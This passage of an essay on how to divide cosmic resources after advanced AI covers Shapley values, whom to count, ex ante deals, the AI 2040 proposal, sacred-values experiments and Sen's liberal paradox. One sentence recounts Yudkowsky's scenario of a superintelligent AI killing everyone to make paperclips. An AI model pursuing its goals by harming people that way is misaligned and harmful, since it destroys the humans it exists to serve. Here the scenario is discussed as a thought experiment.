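The result depends on how the arbitrator measures a set of policies. Suppose two factions disagree about how far from Earth a nature reserve should extend. If the arbitrator measures by distance, the border falls halfway to the edge of the reachable region, and the reserve takes up an eighth of the volume. Measuring by volume puts the border 79% of the way out, and the reserve takes up half. The proof also assumes that the players are rarely indifferent between policies, so it doesn't cover gardeners who don't care what happens beyond the garden. And a faction that expected to win a war would need some reason to take part in the arbitration.

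### Dividing what cooperation adds

People who pool their resources may produce more than they could separately. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the total according to how much each party adds when the parties join one at a time. A party's share, called its Shapley value, is the average of what it adds over every possible order of joining.

In 2009 Wei Dai posted an example involving black holes on LessWrong, an online forum. Any useful work produces entropy, the disorder that waste heat carries, which a civilisation has to put somewhere. A black hole can hold entropy in proportion to the square of its mass. People can therefore do more work in total if they combine their matter in one black hole than if they each build their own.

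Suppose one person owns 1 unit of matter and another owns 3. Alone they can produce 1² = 1 and 3² = 9, and together 4² = 16. If the small owner joins first, she adds 1 and the large owner adds 15. If the large owner joins first, he adds 9 and she adds 7. If each receives the average of what they add in the two orders, she gets (1 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4 and he gets (15 + 9) ÷ 2 = 12, which is 3 more than each could produce alone.

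*The Shapley Value*, a column from the American Mathematical Society, explains that Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. For example, a party that never adds anything must get nothing, and parties that add the same must get the same.

The shares of 4 and 12 are also proportional to the amounts of matter the two people own, but only because output rises with the square. If output rose with the cube, they could produce 1 and 27 alone and 64 together, and their Shapley values would be 19 and 45. The large owner could then gain by giving one unit each to three friends. The four owners would be identical and get 16 each, so the friends would have 48 between them instead of 45.

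Dai's example also assumes that people already own matter. Someone who starts with none adds nothing and gets nothing, so the rule can't correct an unfair starting point.

### Whom to count

Equal shares require a decision about whether each person or each value system gets an equal share. Suppose ten billion people hold three value systems, with 6 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion followers. If each value system gets a third of the resources, a follower of the smallest gets six times as much as a follower of the largest. If the smallest group then splits into two schools, there are four value systems, and its 1 billion people get half of the resources. Every group would have a reason to split, and somebody would have to judge which disagreements were real.

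If shares are set by counting people, a faction gains nothing by splitting, but it can gain by copying its members. A faction of a million digital minds that doubled every week would outnumber 8 billion humans after 13 weeks. After 20 weeks it would make up more than 99% of the population.

A reader raised this problem in response to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong. The post's author suggested counting all the clones of one mind as a single entity. That makes sense when the copies are first made, but after a century apart two copies might be as different as siblings, and one could fairly object to having only half a share.

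A cut-off date would also stop the race to copy, provided nobody knew it in advance. Another solution is to make new minds share their creator's portion. A person who made 999 copies of herself would then have a thousandth of a share, and so would each copy. She would gain no resources by copying herself, but if she did it anyway, the copies would start life poor because of a choice they didn't make.

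Future beings are harder still to count because their number depends on who gets the resources. If one group would fill a galaxy with a trillion people and another would build a single monastery there, dividing resources according to how many people will ever live in each group would give the first nearly everything. That rewards whoever plans the largest population. A settlement could instead protect future beings with rights, or reserve resources for them to claim later.

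Shares could also be proportional to people's current wealth. *If stars were given out today* calculates that a person would then get one star in the Milky Way for every $4,500 they own. Elon Musk, who had $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get about 100 million stars. People with less than $10,000 make up 39.5% of the population and hold 0.5% of the wealth, so on average they would get about an eightieth of an equal share.

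### Before anyone knows who will win

Equal shares are easiest to accept in an ex ante agreement, made before the parties know who will hold power.

Philosophers have long used imaginary agreements of this kind to work out what is fair. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked which society a person would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming anyone in it. He concluded that a rational person would choose the one with the highest average wellbeing. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own place in society or even the odds of each place. He thought they would want the worst position to be as good as possible. Suppose one society has nine positions worth 100 and one worth 10, while another has ten positions worth 60. Harsanyi's chooser would take the first society, which has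 an average of 91, and Rawls's would take the second.

Rival factions early in a race are at least partly behind a real veil of ignorance, because they don't yet fully know which will be stronger. Suppose each faction in the nine-to-one example is equally likely to turn out to be the one with 90% odds. If they agree on equal shares now, each will get half of the resources, which is worth √0.5 = 0.71 to a faction that values a share at its square root. If they wait until the odds are known and then use Nash's solution, the outcome will be worth 0.96 to the stronger faction and 0.29 to the weaker, an average of 0.62. If they fight, it will be worth 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.50.

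| What the factions do | Square-root values | Proportional values | Proportional values, and war destroys half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on halves beforehand | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bargain once the odds are known | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With proportional values, an early agreement is worth no more than a later one, even if war is destructive. Either agreement divides the whole, and a faction that is indifferent to risk values an uncertain share as much as a certain share of the same average size. It should still agree early if later talks might fail. With a 20% chance of a destructive war, waiting is worth 0.45.

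The veil has to leave both factions quite unsure which of them will turn out stronger. A faction that thinks it has more than about a 63% chance of being the stronger would rather wait and bargain than accept half. The two could still settle early on unequal shares. If both think that one of them has a 70% chance of being the stronger, any deal that gives that faction between 57% and 76% of the resources is better for both than waiting.

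Even a good early deal gives whichever faction turns out to be stronger a reason to break it, because that faction has 0.71 under the agreement and could expect 0.90 from a war. The deal holds only if something makes breaking it worse than keeping it, for example if other groups would side with the victim and cut the aggressor's chance of winning below 71%.

Factions can also make deals that depend on facts nobody knows yet. Depending on how fast spacecraft can travel, there may be 20 million galaxies within reach or 20 billion. Suppose one group values resources logarithmically and another in proportion to their amount. Instead of splitting everything equally, they could agree that the first group will get 90% if there are 20 million galaxies and 40% if there are 20 billion. If both outcomes are equally likely, both groups expect to gain. Compared with an equal split, the first group gets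 80% more in the small case and 20% less in the large one, which is a net gain on a logarithmic scale. The second gives up 8 million galaxies in one case for 2 billion in the other. They have to agree before they learn how many galaxies are within reach, because after that one group would do better with an equal split.

### What became of a company's promise

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. One possible threshold is 1% of the world's economic output, now more than a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs little if made early. If a company has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such profits, promising half of them costs it, on average, a two-thousandth of the windfall, and it gets the goodwill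 immediately.

No leading AI company is known to have signed the clause, but OpenAI made a similar promise. When it took outside investors in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 the company replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of them, and a right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

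The new terms may be better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is modestly successful, since the nonprofit no longer has to wait for investors to reach their cap, but they are much worse for it if OpenAI is enormously successful. If an early stake had grown 10,000-fold, the cap would have sent 99% of it to the nonprofit. OpenAI abandoned the promise once very large returns had begun to look possible, which is when an agreement made in advance is supposed to bind.

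Share ownership could matter far beyond Earth. *On owning galaxies* reports that some serious people expect to trade OpenAI stock for moons and galaxies, and attributes this expectation to a lack of imagination about what superintelligence would change.

### Two galaxies each

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, contains the most detailed plan for dividing cosmic resources. The project, a research group known for its AI scenarios, presents this one as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team worried talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington, so it moved the subject to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance.

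The basic proposal would give everyone a claim to an equal share of space, which they could sell. A commenter on *AI 2040: Plan A*, the Alignment Forum announcement, puts each share at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly two galaxies. Rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere. The supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, a reserve of 10% for people who behaved altruistically, and a gradual release of resources, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

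The supplement gives a reason for equal shares that even a selfish reader might accept. If people expect bargaining power to settle who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years of AI development gathering power instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

A gradual release loses little at first. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the first seven portions would be handed out within 10 million years, when the expansion of the universe would have carried only about 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach. The tenth portion would wait 10 billion years, and most of it would be out of reach by then.

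The July post on permanent inequality argues against the right to sell, because people who are rich today would buy up other people's galaxies and keep them forever. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy determines how long a mind can keep running, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The post compares the plan to Russia's privatisation after the fall of the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

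A commenter on the Alignment Forum doubted that many people would sell. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, or $50,000 for each of ten billion people, so buyers could not offer much for two galaxies. Buyers would be much richer in the scenario itself, where an income paid to every citizen reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. But sellers would be richer too, and would have less need to sell cheaply than Russians did in the 1990s. Ownership would probably concentrate more slowly than the critic fears, though in a permanent market it would have a very long time to do so.

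The critic would forbid sales altogether, as many countries do with organs. This would stop many of the moral trades that make sharing worthwhile. A villager who wanted to stay near Earth, for example, couldn't sell two distant galaxies to a utilitarian. The critic would also allocate only the space within 1,000 light years of Earth now, and leave each shell beyond that to some future competition or civic process. Since the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, this would leave almost everything undecided.

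### What governments have claimed

By late 2026 governments had agreed on very little of this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it gives no formula for sharing what is there. When the Stanford Emerging Technology Review described the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for the peaceful use of lunar resources, fifty countries had signed them, but Russia and China had not.

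On 3 November 2026 President Trump issued an "American Declaration of Freedom in Space", which sets out American hopes for settling the solar system and beyond (Smith, 2026, *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*). He called space a frontier for all humanity and also asserted America's right to settle the solar system under its own law (Dinner, 2026, *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*). He called for "a permanent presence by American citizens" (Novelly, 2026, *Trump calls for space development on election night*). Other countries have no duty to respect the proclamation, because it is not a treaty.

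### Deciding without knowing

Parties who agree on shares before they know who will win also know little else about the future they are dividing. They might measure shares in galaxies when energy is what matters, or define "person" in a way that excludes most minds.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a related case against planning a radical transition. Karl Marx correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating power. He concluded that capitalism had to be replaced, but he failed to foresee how liberal institutions would respond. LawAI points out that wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and power is more widely spread. The comparison is weaker if AI changes the world in a few years, because unions, mass voting and welfare states took generations to develop.

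Forethought recommends starting work now on a legal framework for property claims in space (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*), but delaying the decisions themselves and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary (*How to Make the Future Better*). *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started five years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

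Delay is risky, however, since the factions may learn who is ahead before they learn what is worth having. They could avoid this by fixing the shares early and leaving their use open. Like Drexler, *Carving up the future* recommends drafting principles in advance, and it notes that the US Constitution borrowed from John Locke. The drafts would begin with things nearly everyone wants to rule out, such as an immortal sadistic dictator or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

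Temporary terms also work only for things people can undo. Governments could renegotiate the terms for a satellite network, but nobody can recall a spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore suggests delaying launches until people have had time to decide what rules the craft should carry.

### People who were not at the table

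An agreement between two factions can be fair to both of them but unfair to everyone else. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, so if they split the cosmos equally between themselves, four-fifths of humanity would get nothing unless the two chose to share. In *AI 2040*, other countries join as observers without a real vote and in return get access to AI and part of the wealth it creates. This is more generous than leaving them out, but the two strongest powers still set the terms.

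People who are not yet born can't take part in the agreement. If a division gives each government its own region of space, it also gives that government power over everyone who will ever live there. A commenter on the Alignment Forum suggested adding a right to leave to the rules against slavery and torture. Another worried that settlers could tell their AIs to keep them and their children faithful to one religion forever, in which case few would want to leave.

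Rawls might reply that an agreement can be fair to absent people if they would have accepted it without knowing who they would be. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people are not bound by promises they never made. A hypothetical agreement can still show that its terms are reasonable. But if people should obey the terms because they are fair, rather than because somebody signed them, later generations who find them unfair have good grounds to ask for new ones.

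## Moral limits on bargaining

Later generations might reject a settlement because its terms are unfair to them. Other people would refuse to sign one, however large their share, because they think some things should never be part of a bargain. They may have commitments they wouldn't trade for anything, or they may think a rival's goals deserve no share of cosmic resources.

### Integrity

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of such commitments in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with much more zeal. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, because the research would then go more slowly. Williams objected that this advice treats George's deepest convictions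 as one more factor in a calculation. If George set them aside whenever the calculation went against them, his actions would no longer come from what he believes, and he would lose his integrity.

Tomasik's deal between animal welfarists and deep ecologists raises the same difficulty. It leaves 40% of wild animal suffering in place, so a welfarist who had spent her life trying to end that suffering might have to help protect what remained. She could agree that the deal was better than a 50% chance of losing everything and still be unable to sign it.

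Williams didn't think integrity settles every case. In another of his examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but that the choice was much harder than utilitarians make it look.

Deontologists, who judge acts by duties as well as results, often think that people must not do certain wrongs even to prevent more wrongs of the same kind. Nozick called such rules side constraints. Suppose one group offers to free a thousand slaves if another group will enslave one person. Someone who only wanted to minimize slavery would accept, but someone with a side constraint against it would refuse, even if the offer were to free a million. Some deontologists allow exceptions when the stakes are catastrophic. But with billions of galaxies at stake, almost any decision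 might qualify, and the constraint would then rule out very little.

Ord replies that side constraints rule out only trades that require someone to break them. When Victoria gives money and Paul stops eating meat, neither does anything that either one's morality forbids. He accepts that a deontologist may gain less from trade, since a vegetarian might care much more about not eating meat herself than about persuading others to stop. But if she avoids meat because animals suffer, she should see at least some value in other people avoiding it too.

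People can also compromise without changing their minds. In *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, Räikkä (2025) describes two doctors who disagree about which of two medicines a patient needs. They agree to try one for three days and then switch to the other, though each still thinks the other is mistaken. He concludes that compromises over principles are not inherently harder to reach than compromises over interests. That seems right when each side thinks the other's plan is merely worse than its own, but it is less convincing when one side thinks the other's plan is evil, as a doctor would if he thought the other's medicine was poison.

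### Complicity

A person can share the blame for a wrong that someone else commits. Ord nevertheless suggests that people with side constraints might have extra reasons to trade. For example, someone might think that she must not lie to prevent suffering but may persuade another person to lie. A critic would answer that she shares the blame for the lie if she arranges it.

The parties to a settlement over cosmic resources could become involved in their rivals' conduct to different degrees. They might only stop fighting a group they condemn, or they might also recognise its ownership of a galaxy, sell it equipment, or promise to defend its borders against anyone who tried to help the inhabitants. Someone who objected to complicity could accept the ceasefire and refuse the rest.

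Most people would have no direct part in the negotiations. Kirshner (2018), in *Compromise and Representative Government*, points out that politicians make compromises on behalf of citizens who might never have agreed to them. F. W. de Klerk negotiated the end of apartheid in South Africa while many white South Africans still didn't respect their Black compatriots. A leader's signature is therefore weak evidence that followers accept the deal, and those who opposed it can fairly claim that they are not to blame for it.

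### Paying people to be good

Paul gives up meat to help the poor but still thinks animals don't matter. Under a moral theory that gives weight to intentions, his act might have little worth. Ord replies that Victoria's act of persuading him may have moral value even if his own act has none. He adds that it would be odd if a theory did not count a world in which poor people get help as better. He also points out that societies already use the threat of prison to give people a selfish reason not to murder.

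He adds a reply for virtue ethicists, who care most about character. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. By the same process, a man who avoids meat for money might grow more compassionate toward animals.

Financial incentives can also increase the behaviour they are meant to discourage. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service and felt less guilty about being late. This was one experiment with small sums, and larger fines might have worked. But it suggests a risk for a settlement meant to last millions of years. If a group refrains from cruelty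 only because others pay it to, the cruelty may return when the payments stop.

Some people object to payment because of who would get the goods. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, review disputes over trades such as paid organ donation, where worries about dignity and exploitation conflict with the benefit of having more organs. They find that public support depends partly on whether the rules separate paying for something from deciding who receives it. For example, a public body could pay donors and still give the organs to the patients who need them most.

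Payment might also reward people for taking up a vice. For example, someone might start eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord trusts people to stop making offers that do more harm than good, but they would first have to notice the harm, and it is hard to tell who would have had the vice anyway.

### Experiments on sacred values

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. The researchers asked students from political groups about routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and about buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the second set. Socialists, liberals and conservatives all found the second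 set much more offensive, but libertarians hardly minded it.

In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy, Johnny, or on equipment and salaries. Outrage averaged 5.41 if he chose the equipment and salaries and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. When he saved Johnny, outrage averaged 1.51 after a quick decision and 3.43 after long thought. When he instead had to choose which of two dying boys would get a single liver, long thought lowered outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. A negotiator who carefully considered an offer of galaxies in return for a holy site might therefore lose followers' trust even after turning it down.

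The participants in these experiments had nothing at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put similar questions to people in the middle of a war over land. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. About half of the students identified with the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad.

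All the participants opposed the compromises that the researchers described. Some also said that no benefit to their people could justify giving up the thing in question. The researchers called these people moral absolutists, and they made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. Two of the experiments used these terms:

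| Version | Settlers | Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians get a state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| With a material benefit | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

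The symbolic concessions had almost no practical value. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so it made no difference in practice whether Palestinians also gave up the claim to return.

The material benefits made non-absolutists less hostile to the deals but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deals. Some versions offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and that also backfired.

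Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by about half, the odds that settlers would strongly support violence by three-quarters, and the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide bombing by about half. Participants didn't think the symbolic versions were more likely to bring peace, so greater optimism doesn't explain the change. The deals were hypothetical, though, and answering a survey is easier than voting for a real treaty.

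Atran and Axelrod (2008) report in *Reframing Sacred Values* that leaders gave similar answers. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When the interviewers added large sums in American aid, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said yes to an apology, but only as a beginning, since Palestinians had also lost houses and land. A symbolic concession could open talks, but leaders still expected to negotiate over material things afterwards. The concession also had to be sincere. Many people in the Arab world dismissed Donald Rumsfeld's 2004 apology for the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib because he blamed it on a few soldiers.

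Some researchers doubt that sacred values are as absolute as people claim. Tetlock (2003) found that people often accept a trade they had called unthinkable once someone describes it as a routine decision or a tragic choice. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, answers that people in real wars do give up their lives, and sometimes their families, for such values. In one of his team's tests, some people refused real money to write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and burn it, even though no one would learn their names.

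Absolutists also don't rule out every agreement. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* estimated how representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians valued 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. But these results describe each population as a whole, and a small minority that rejects a deal can still wreck it by force.

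Bargainers over the long-term future could learn from this to apologise or recognise a claim before they offer resources. For moral trade in general, Ord also mentions a special currency that people could spend only on moral goods, so that nobody would feel they had sold a principle for cash.

Treating a value as sacred shows how strongly people hold it, but they can hold a terrible conclusion just as strongly. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, Sloman gives the example of Paul Jennings Hill, who killed a doctor and the doctor's bodyguard because he believed that abortion was murder.

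### Rotten compromises

Besides protecting their own commitments, people may refuse to give a rival's values any share. The philosopher Avishai Margalit defended a limited version of this refusal in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He thought that people should often give up some justice for peace, but that nobody should ever agree to a rotten compromise, which he defined as one that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime of systematic cruelty and humiliation. His examples include the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He argued that the agreement was rotten more because it was made with Hitler than because of the territory given up, since Nazism attacked the idea that all human beings count morally.

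By Margalit's standard, Tomasik's compromise with the slaveholding farmer would be rotten, and so ruled out, if it kept some people enslaved, even if it were more than 99% against slavery. Tomasik's method treats the remaining fraction of a percent as a small loss.

Margalit also thought that a compromise recognises the other side as a legitimate party. Kirshner disputes this for compromises that leaders make on their citizens' behalf. He also doubts that compromise is a good way to show respect for victims of injustice, and says it would be better to meet their demands. He thinks compromising with people who profited from the injustice is more likely to express deference or collusion.

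### Tolerating the intolerant

Liberal philosophers have faced a version of this problem in domestic politics. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that if a society tolerates everyone, including people who want to destroy tolerance, they may succeed. He called this the paradox of tolerance. He thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to use force against people who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

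In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that members of an intolerant sect would have no right to complain if others restricted their freedom, since people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But he would allow such restrictions only when the tolerant have good reason to believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. He also hoped that a sect living under a just constitution would gradually come to value freedom.

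Popper and Rawls were both concerned with people who threaten the freedom of their fellow citizens. In a divided cosmos, a sect might treat the inhabitants of its own galaxy horribly without threatening anyone outside it. Rawls's principle of equal liberty would give those inhabitants rights, but nobody could justify restricting the sect by its danger to outsiders.

### People who like paperclips

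A group's goals can also be strange without being cruel. Joe Carlsmith discusses such groups in an essay on how to treat agents with different values. He starts from a scenario made famous by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also have a reason to kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Most people would not kill everyone for this reason, which he takes as evidence that human ethics includes what he calls niceness. A nice agent gives some weight to what other agents want, simply because they want it.

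He then imagines a human sect whose members mainly want to make paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. Anyone who still wanted to stop them would have what writers on this topic call nosy preferences, and Carlsmith calls meddling preferences.

If the sect became richer and more influential than all other groups combined by fair means, it would use most of the cosmos for paperclips, while everyone else kept a safe and spacious home. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to one country beating another to an empty territory, which is very different from an invasion. Other groups could compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies, but they would lack the justification for violence that they would have against someone trying to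 kill them. He warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the closer they come to demanding that everyone have the same values.

Carlsmith also thinks niceness has limits. He rejects the view that every preference counts equally, partly because sadists have preferences too. Just as parents may not torture their children in their own living room, he would forbid people to abuse digital minds on their own computers. He would not tolerate sadists who want private torture chambers or people who demand the right to own suffering slaves. Intervening in these cases, he argues, usually means crossing a boundary to stop someone else from violating one.

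### Testing possible lines

Suppose a group wants to fill its galaxy with minds that suffer and promises to leave everyone else alone. Most people would want to exclude this project, but it is surprisingly hard to state a rule that excludes it without also excluding harmless ones.

One possible limit is a ban on harming unwilling beings. Taken literally, it would stop parents from vaccinating a frightened toddler, so it would need an exception for harm that benefits the person harmed. The ban also wouldn't protect minds that a group had designed to accept their own suffering, like the slaves in Nozick's thought experiment who want to live in their master's world.

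A rule against creating victims would instead consider the whole life, forbidding anyone to create a being whose life would be worse for it than no life at all. The rule covers minds that hate their suffering, but whether it covers minds that accept their suffering depends on what makes a life bad. A hedonist would say that a life of agony is bad however the mind feels about it, while a preference-satisfactionist might say that the mind is getting what it wants. The rule could also forbid things that many people value. Deep ecologists who seeded planets with wild animals would create many creatures that starve or get eaten soon after birth. Any civilisation of trillions would also include some miserable lives, so the rule would have to distinguish suffering that people intend from suffering they fail to prevent.

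The third possibility is to exclude only those who claim rights that they won't grant to others. This would exclude conquerors, but not a group that kept every treaty. One could also ask the group's members to imagine being one of the minds they create. Most people would then give up the project, but the philosopher R. M. Hare saw that a true fanatic might not. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he described a Nazi so committed to his ideal that he would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

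| Group | No harm to the unwilling | No creating victims | No refusing reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-abiding paperclip makers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Conquerors | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Makers of minds that hate their suffering | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Makers of minds that accept their suffering | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Ecologists who seed planets with wild animals | Excluded | Probably excluded | Allowed |

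The rule against creating victims does best on the hard cases, but it would need a separate rule against conquest. It also can't be neutral between value systems, because people have to agree on what makes a life bad before they can apply the rule.

### Who draws the line

Carlsmith admits that liberalism is not neutral and that drawing these lines probably requires specific human values. But it is unclear whose values to use, and past majorities would have confidently excluded heretics and gay people. Outrage is not a reliable guide either, since Tetlock and colleagues found that people's politics strongly affected which trades outraged them.

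Ord considers the possibility that a correct moral view exists but nobody holds it. A trade could then please everyone involved and still make the world worse. He thinks this is unlikely to happen regularly, because people's moral views probably cluster somewhere near the truth. If so, agreement among very different value systems is some evidence that a moral limit is in the right place. Utilitarians, Christians, Kantians and most other groups would condemn a galaxy of tortured minds, but would disagree about a galaxy of paperclips.

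The people who decide which groups to exclude from a settlement may gain from excluding them, because each exclusion leaves more galaxies for the remaining groups. A settlement could reduce this temptation by putting an excluded group's share in a reserve that no other group could use. It could also ban particular uses of resources instead of excluding groups. Sadists, for example, would keep their galaxy but would not be allowed to torture anyone in it.

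AI systems raise the question of who gets a say. Yudkowsky once proposed that an extremely capable AI should do what all of humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Carlsmith thinks that the reasons for including all humans, such as fairness, also support including AIs that matter morally and already share the world with us. The objection that these AIs' values are too different and would make the future worse would also exclude many humans, and in the end it could justify the programmers of the extremely capable AI in consulting only themselves.

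### When the excluded group can fight

Carlsmith says liberalism needs hard power to defend itself against agents who won't respect its boundaries. If a group that wants to create suffering minds is powerful enough, refusing to bargain with it may lead to war.

In the earlier nine-to-one example, each faction values a share of the resources at its square root, and the winner of a war takes everything. Suppose the weaker faction wants to fill its share with suffering minds. It would accept any share above 1% if the deal allowed this. If the deal forbade suffering minds, and the faction valued other uses of resources half as much, it would need at least 4%. The stronger faction would concede up to 19% to avoid a war, so they could make a deal that created no victims.

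But the stronger faction would probably see defeat as much worse than getting nothing. If it thinks a cosmos full of suffering would be as bad as total control would be good, it scores defeat at −1 instead of 0. Its expected score from war falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so it would concede up to 36%. The weaker faction could therefore gain by having crueller plans, which gives harmless groups a reason to adopt such plans.

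The stronger faction could remove most of that incentive by never offering a cruel group more than a harmless group of the same strength would get, which is about 8.4% under Nash's solution. The weaker faction would do better by accepting this than by fighting if it valued other uses of resources at least about a third as much as making suffering minds.

No such offer would work on a faction that cared only about creating suffering. The others would have to fight it or let it have some victims. War would carry a 10% chance that suffering filled everything, while a deal could limit it to slightly more than 1% of the resources, so someone who wanted to minimize expected suffering would accept the deal. Margalit would refuse because the agreement would establish a regime of cruelty, and a deontologist might refuse to promise the faction that nobody would interfere. The deontologist could still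 offer a ceasefire without that promise, but the faction would have less reason to accept it, since its enemies could attack once they were stronger.

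## Whether the future can be divided into separate parts

Dividing cosmic resources works best when every group has separable values, meaning that its satisfaction depends only on what happens in its own share. A villager who just wants a quiet life near Earth has values of this kind. Nosy preferences are about other people's lives or shares. For example, people who refuse to sign a treaty with a cruel faction care about what happens in galaxies that will never be theirs.

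Many causes can be either local or universal. A sect may want only to worship its god in peace, or it may want everyone to worship that god. One ecologist is content with a large reserve, while another feels a loss whenever anyone builds on wild land, however far away. People who want to prevent suffering usually care about it wherever it happens, so giving them a galaxy of their own doesn't resolve their concern about suffering in other galaxies.

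Pelc argues that people with moral views would rather everyone else shared them. If so, dividing territory will leave nearly every moral disagreement in place, and what matters is how much each group minds that others disagree with it.

Division can also fail when nobody is nosy but two groups want the same place. *Stratified Utopia* mentions the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

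### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even very limited individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society. Nosy preferences can cause this conflict even when only two people and one book are involved.

In Sen's story, the book is *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude doesn't want to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would get even more pleasure from making Prude read it.

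| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) uses sleeping positions as an example. If someone prefers sleeping on their belly to sleeping on their back, society must rank those two outcomes the same way, whatever everyone else wants.

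Lewd has the final say on whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude has the final say on whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers that nobody does, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". These rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks above it.

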